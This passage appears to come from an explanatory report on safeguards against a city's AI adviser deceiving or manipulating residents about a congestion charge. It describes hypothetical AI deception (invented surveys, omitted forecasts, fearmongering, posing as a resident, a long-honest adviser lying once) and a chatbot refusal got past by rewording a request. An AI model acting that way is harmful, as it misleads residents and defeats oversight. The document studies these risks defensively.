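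The number of claims is another problem. Costello and colleagues' AI made about 12 or 13 relevant and checkable claims per conversation, so 100,000 conversations about the charge would produce more than a million claims. Only another AI could check them all, as one did in this study. It could compare a claimed survey with public records, but it could not yet check whether traffic will fall by 15 per cent, only whether the city's model predicts that.

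Letting people sue companies that deceive them could give those companies a reason to take truthfulness seriously. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside knew of no successful major lawsuit over persuasive AI. They also note that American regulators do not evaluate vague boasts such as "the best product ever", presumably because customers know to discount them in advertising. A resident might take "the fairest charge in the country" more seriously from an assistant she trusts. No experiment discussed here shows how much the threat of a lawsuit changes what AI systems say.

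### Developers' tests for manipulation

Developers can test a model for manipulation before releasing it. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend measuring whether a model can persuade people and which methods it uses. One test is OpenAI's Make Me Say, a game in which an AI tries to get its conversation partner to say a particular word without making the partner suspicious. Another AI usually plays the partner, so a developer can run the game many times cheaply. El-Sayed and colleagues also described plans for tests in which a model would try to persuade human participants to download a harmless fake virus. Such tests are difficult because participants must not expect the persuasion, but researchers still have to treat them ethically.

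A simpler test is whether a model will attempt something it should refuse. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of conversations when instructed to, as often as the version without safeguards. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused, so developers can build effective refusals, at least for conspiracy theories.

A chatbot's refusals can depend on how a request is worded. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot refused in five of ten trials to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When they changed the wording to say that some lower-income individuals "may pay more tax", the chatbot agreed in all ten trials. A developer that tested only the first version would have overestimated the safeguard.

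El-Sayed and colleagues also propose classifiers, programs that recognise manipulative text so that a developer can block it or train a model to avoid it. Jigsaw, a Google company, has built classifiers for techniques such as fearmongering and scapegoating. Related safety classifiers have needed as few as 80 labelled examples. These examples show that such tools are feasible, but El-Sayed and colleagues do not report whether their proposals protect users.

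A classifier that checks only the AI's words would miss the ring-road omission, because detecting it requires the forecast. It might also flag the sentence about children with asthma even if the concern was justified. As Klenk argues, a designer's definition of manipulation determines what they look for. A company that defines it as hidden influence may add a disclosure but miss open pressure.

Training on human ratings has a related weakness, because raters may miss manipulation or even reward it. An AI critic could help them spot it. Researchers could also examine the model's internal computations, which would not depend on anyone noticing manipulation in its output. Those methods still had serious limitations when El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024.

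### Institutional proposals that remain untested

A city could also change who does which job. None of the experiments described here has tested the following four proposals with an AI that designs a real policy, so the case for them rests on argument and evidence from other settings.

**Separating design from explanation (untested).** One AI would design the charge and hand over its data, its forecasts and the options it had rejected. An AI from a different company would use those documents to answer residents' questions. The designer could not use residents' replies to make its case more persuasive, and the explainer would have no proposal to defend. But the separation would not fix a slanted investigation. If the designer had counted traffic only inside the zone, the explainer would pass on a favourable but incomplete result. Two models with similar training might also share a slant.

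**Rewarding neither AI for adoption (untested).** The city could pay the designer's supplier for accurate forecasts instead of successful votes, but nobody can check a forecast for a charge that the council rejects. Suppose the supplier earns $50,000 if traffic ends up close to its forecast and thinks this is 80 per cent likely. Its expected payment is $40,000 if the council adopts the charge and nothing if the council rejects it, so it still wants a yes vote. The city could pay $40,000 after a rejection, but a supplier that was less sure of its forecast would then prefer a no vote. A fixed fee avoids both problems but doesn't reward accuracy. Even with a fixed fee, officials may renew the contract of a supplier whose proposals tend to pass.

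**Requiring the strongest case against (untested).** Every briefing would include the best argument for rejecting the proposal, which would make it harder to leave out the ring road. The AI that designed the charge may be the wrong author for that argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, though it used AI judges and, by its own account, a fairly weak measure of those beliefs. An AI that favours the charge might therefore unintentionally write a poor case against it. The city could ask opponents whether they would sign the text, and let them rewrite it if not.

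**A citizens' panel with independent briefing** is untested as a check on AI proposals. Randomly chosen residents would question the AI, hear from experts who had rerun the traffic model, and report to the council before it voted. Unlike people chatting with the AI alone, they would hear one another's questions. In a somewhat encouraging result from Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent after a debate. But those judges were answering factual questions, not deciding on a policy as residents.

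A panel is useful mainly if its members make different mistakes. If each of 25 people independently had a 57.6 per cent chance of being right, their majority would be right about 78 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same misleading briefing, adding more people would hardly help. The experts who brief the panel would therefore need their own data, and preferably a different AI or none. In the evening, panel members might still ask the city's chatbot about the charge. A panel also takes weeks and costs money, so a city could use one for a congestion charge but hardly for every small decision, such as where to put a bus stop.

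### The safeguards and the congestion charge

The table lists ways the city's AI could mislead people and, for each, the safeguard that seems most likely to catch it. These pairings are judgements, because nobody has tested the safeguards on an actual charge.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Evidence for it | How it could still be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI poses as a local mother | Identifying the AI | Labels are believed, but do not make an argument less persuasive | The operator ignores the rule |
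| The mayor has secretly told it to win support | Disclosing its goal | Experiment with a chatbot | The notice is vague |
| It invents a survey of neighbours | Truthfulness rule and fact-checking | Experiments on conspiracy theories | The mayor removes the rule and nobody checks |
| It leaves out the ring road | Opposing AI with access to the forecast | Experiments on factual claims | The opponent is weak or only pretends to oppose |
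| It frightens residents into agreeing | Developer's manipulation test | Mostly proposals | The city uses an untested model |
| It leaves the parking levy off the list | Disclosing rejected options | None | The list contains decoys |
| It designs the charge around what will sell | Separate designer, not paid for adoption | None | Officials still favour suppliers whose proposals pass |
| It counts traffic only inside the zone | Citizens' panel with its own experts | None for this use | The experts use the same counts |

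Several of these safeguards depend on one another. An opposing AI cannot find the ring-road figure unless the city releases the full forecast, and a fact-checker cannot check private conversations unless the city keeps records of them. Releasing the forecast and keeping records would both be cheap, so it would make sense for the city to do them before paying for a panel.

None of the safeguards would reliably catch an adviser that had been honest for years and planned to lie only on this vote. Independent experts would have the best chance, because they would check the forecast without relying on the AI's record. They would still miss a mistake that everyone shared, such as relying on faulty traffic counts. The council could guard against that by having the charge expire after two years unless councillors voted to renew it. By then, they would have real traffic figures to compare with the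 forecast.
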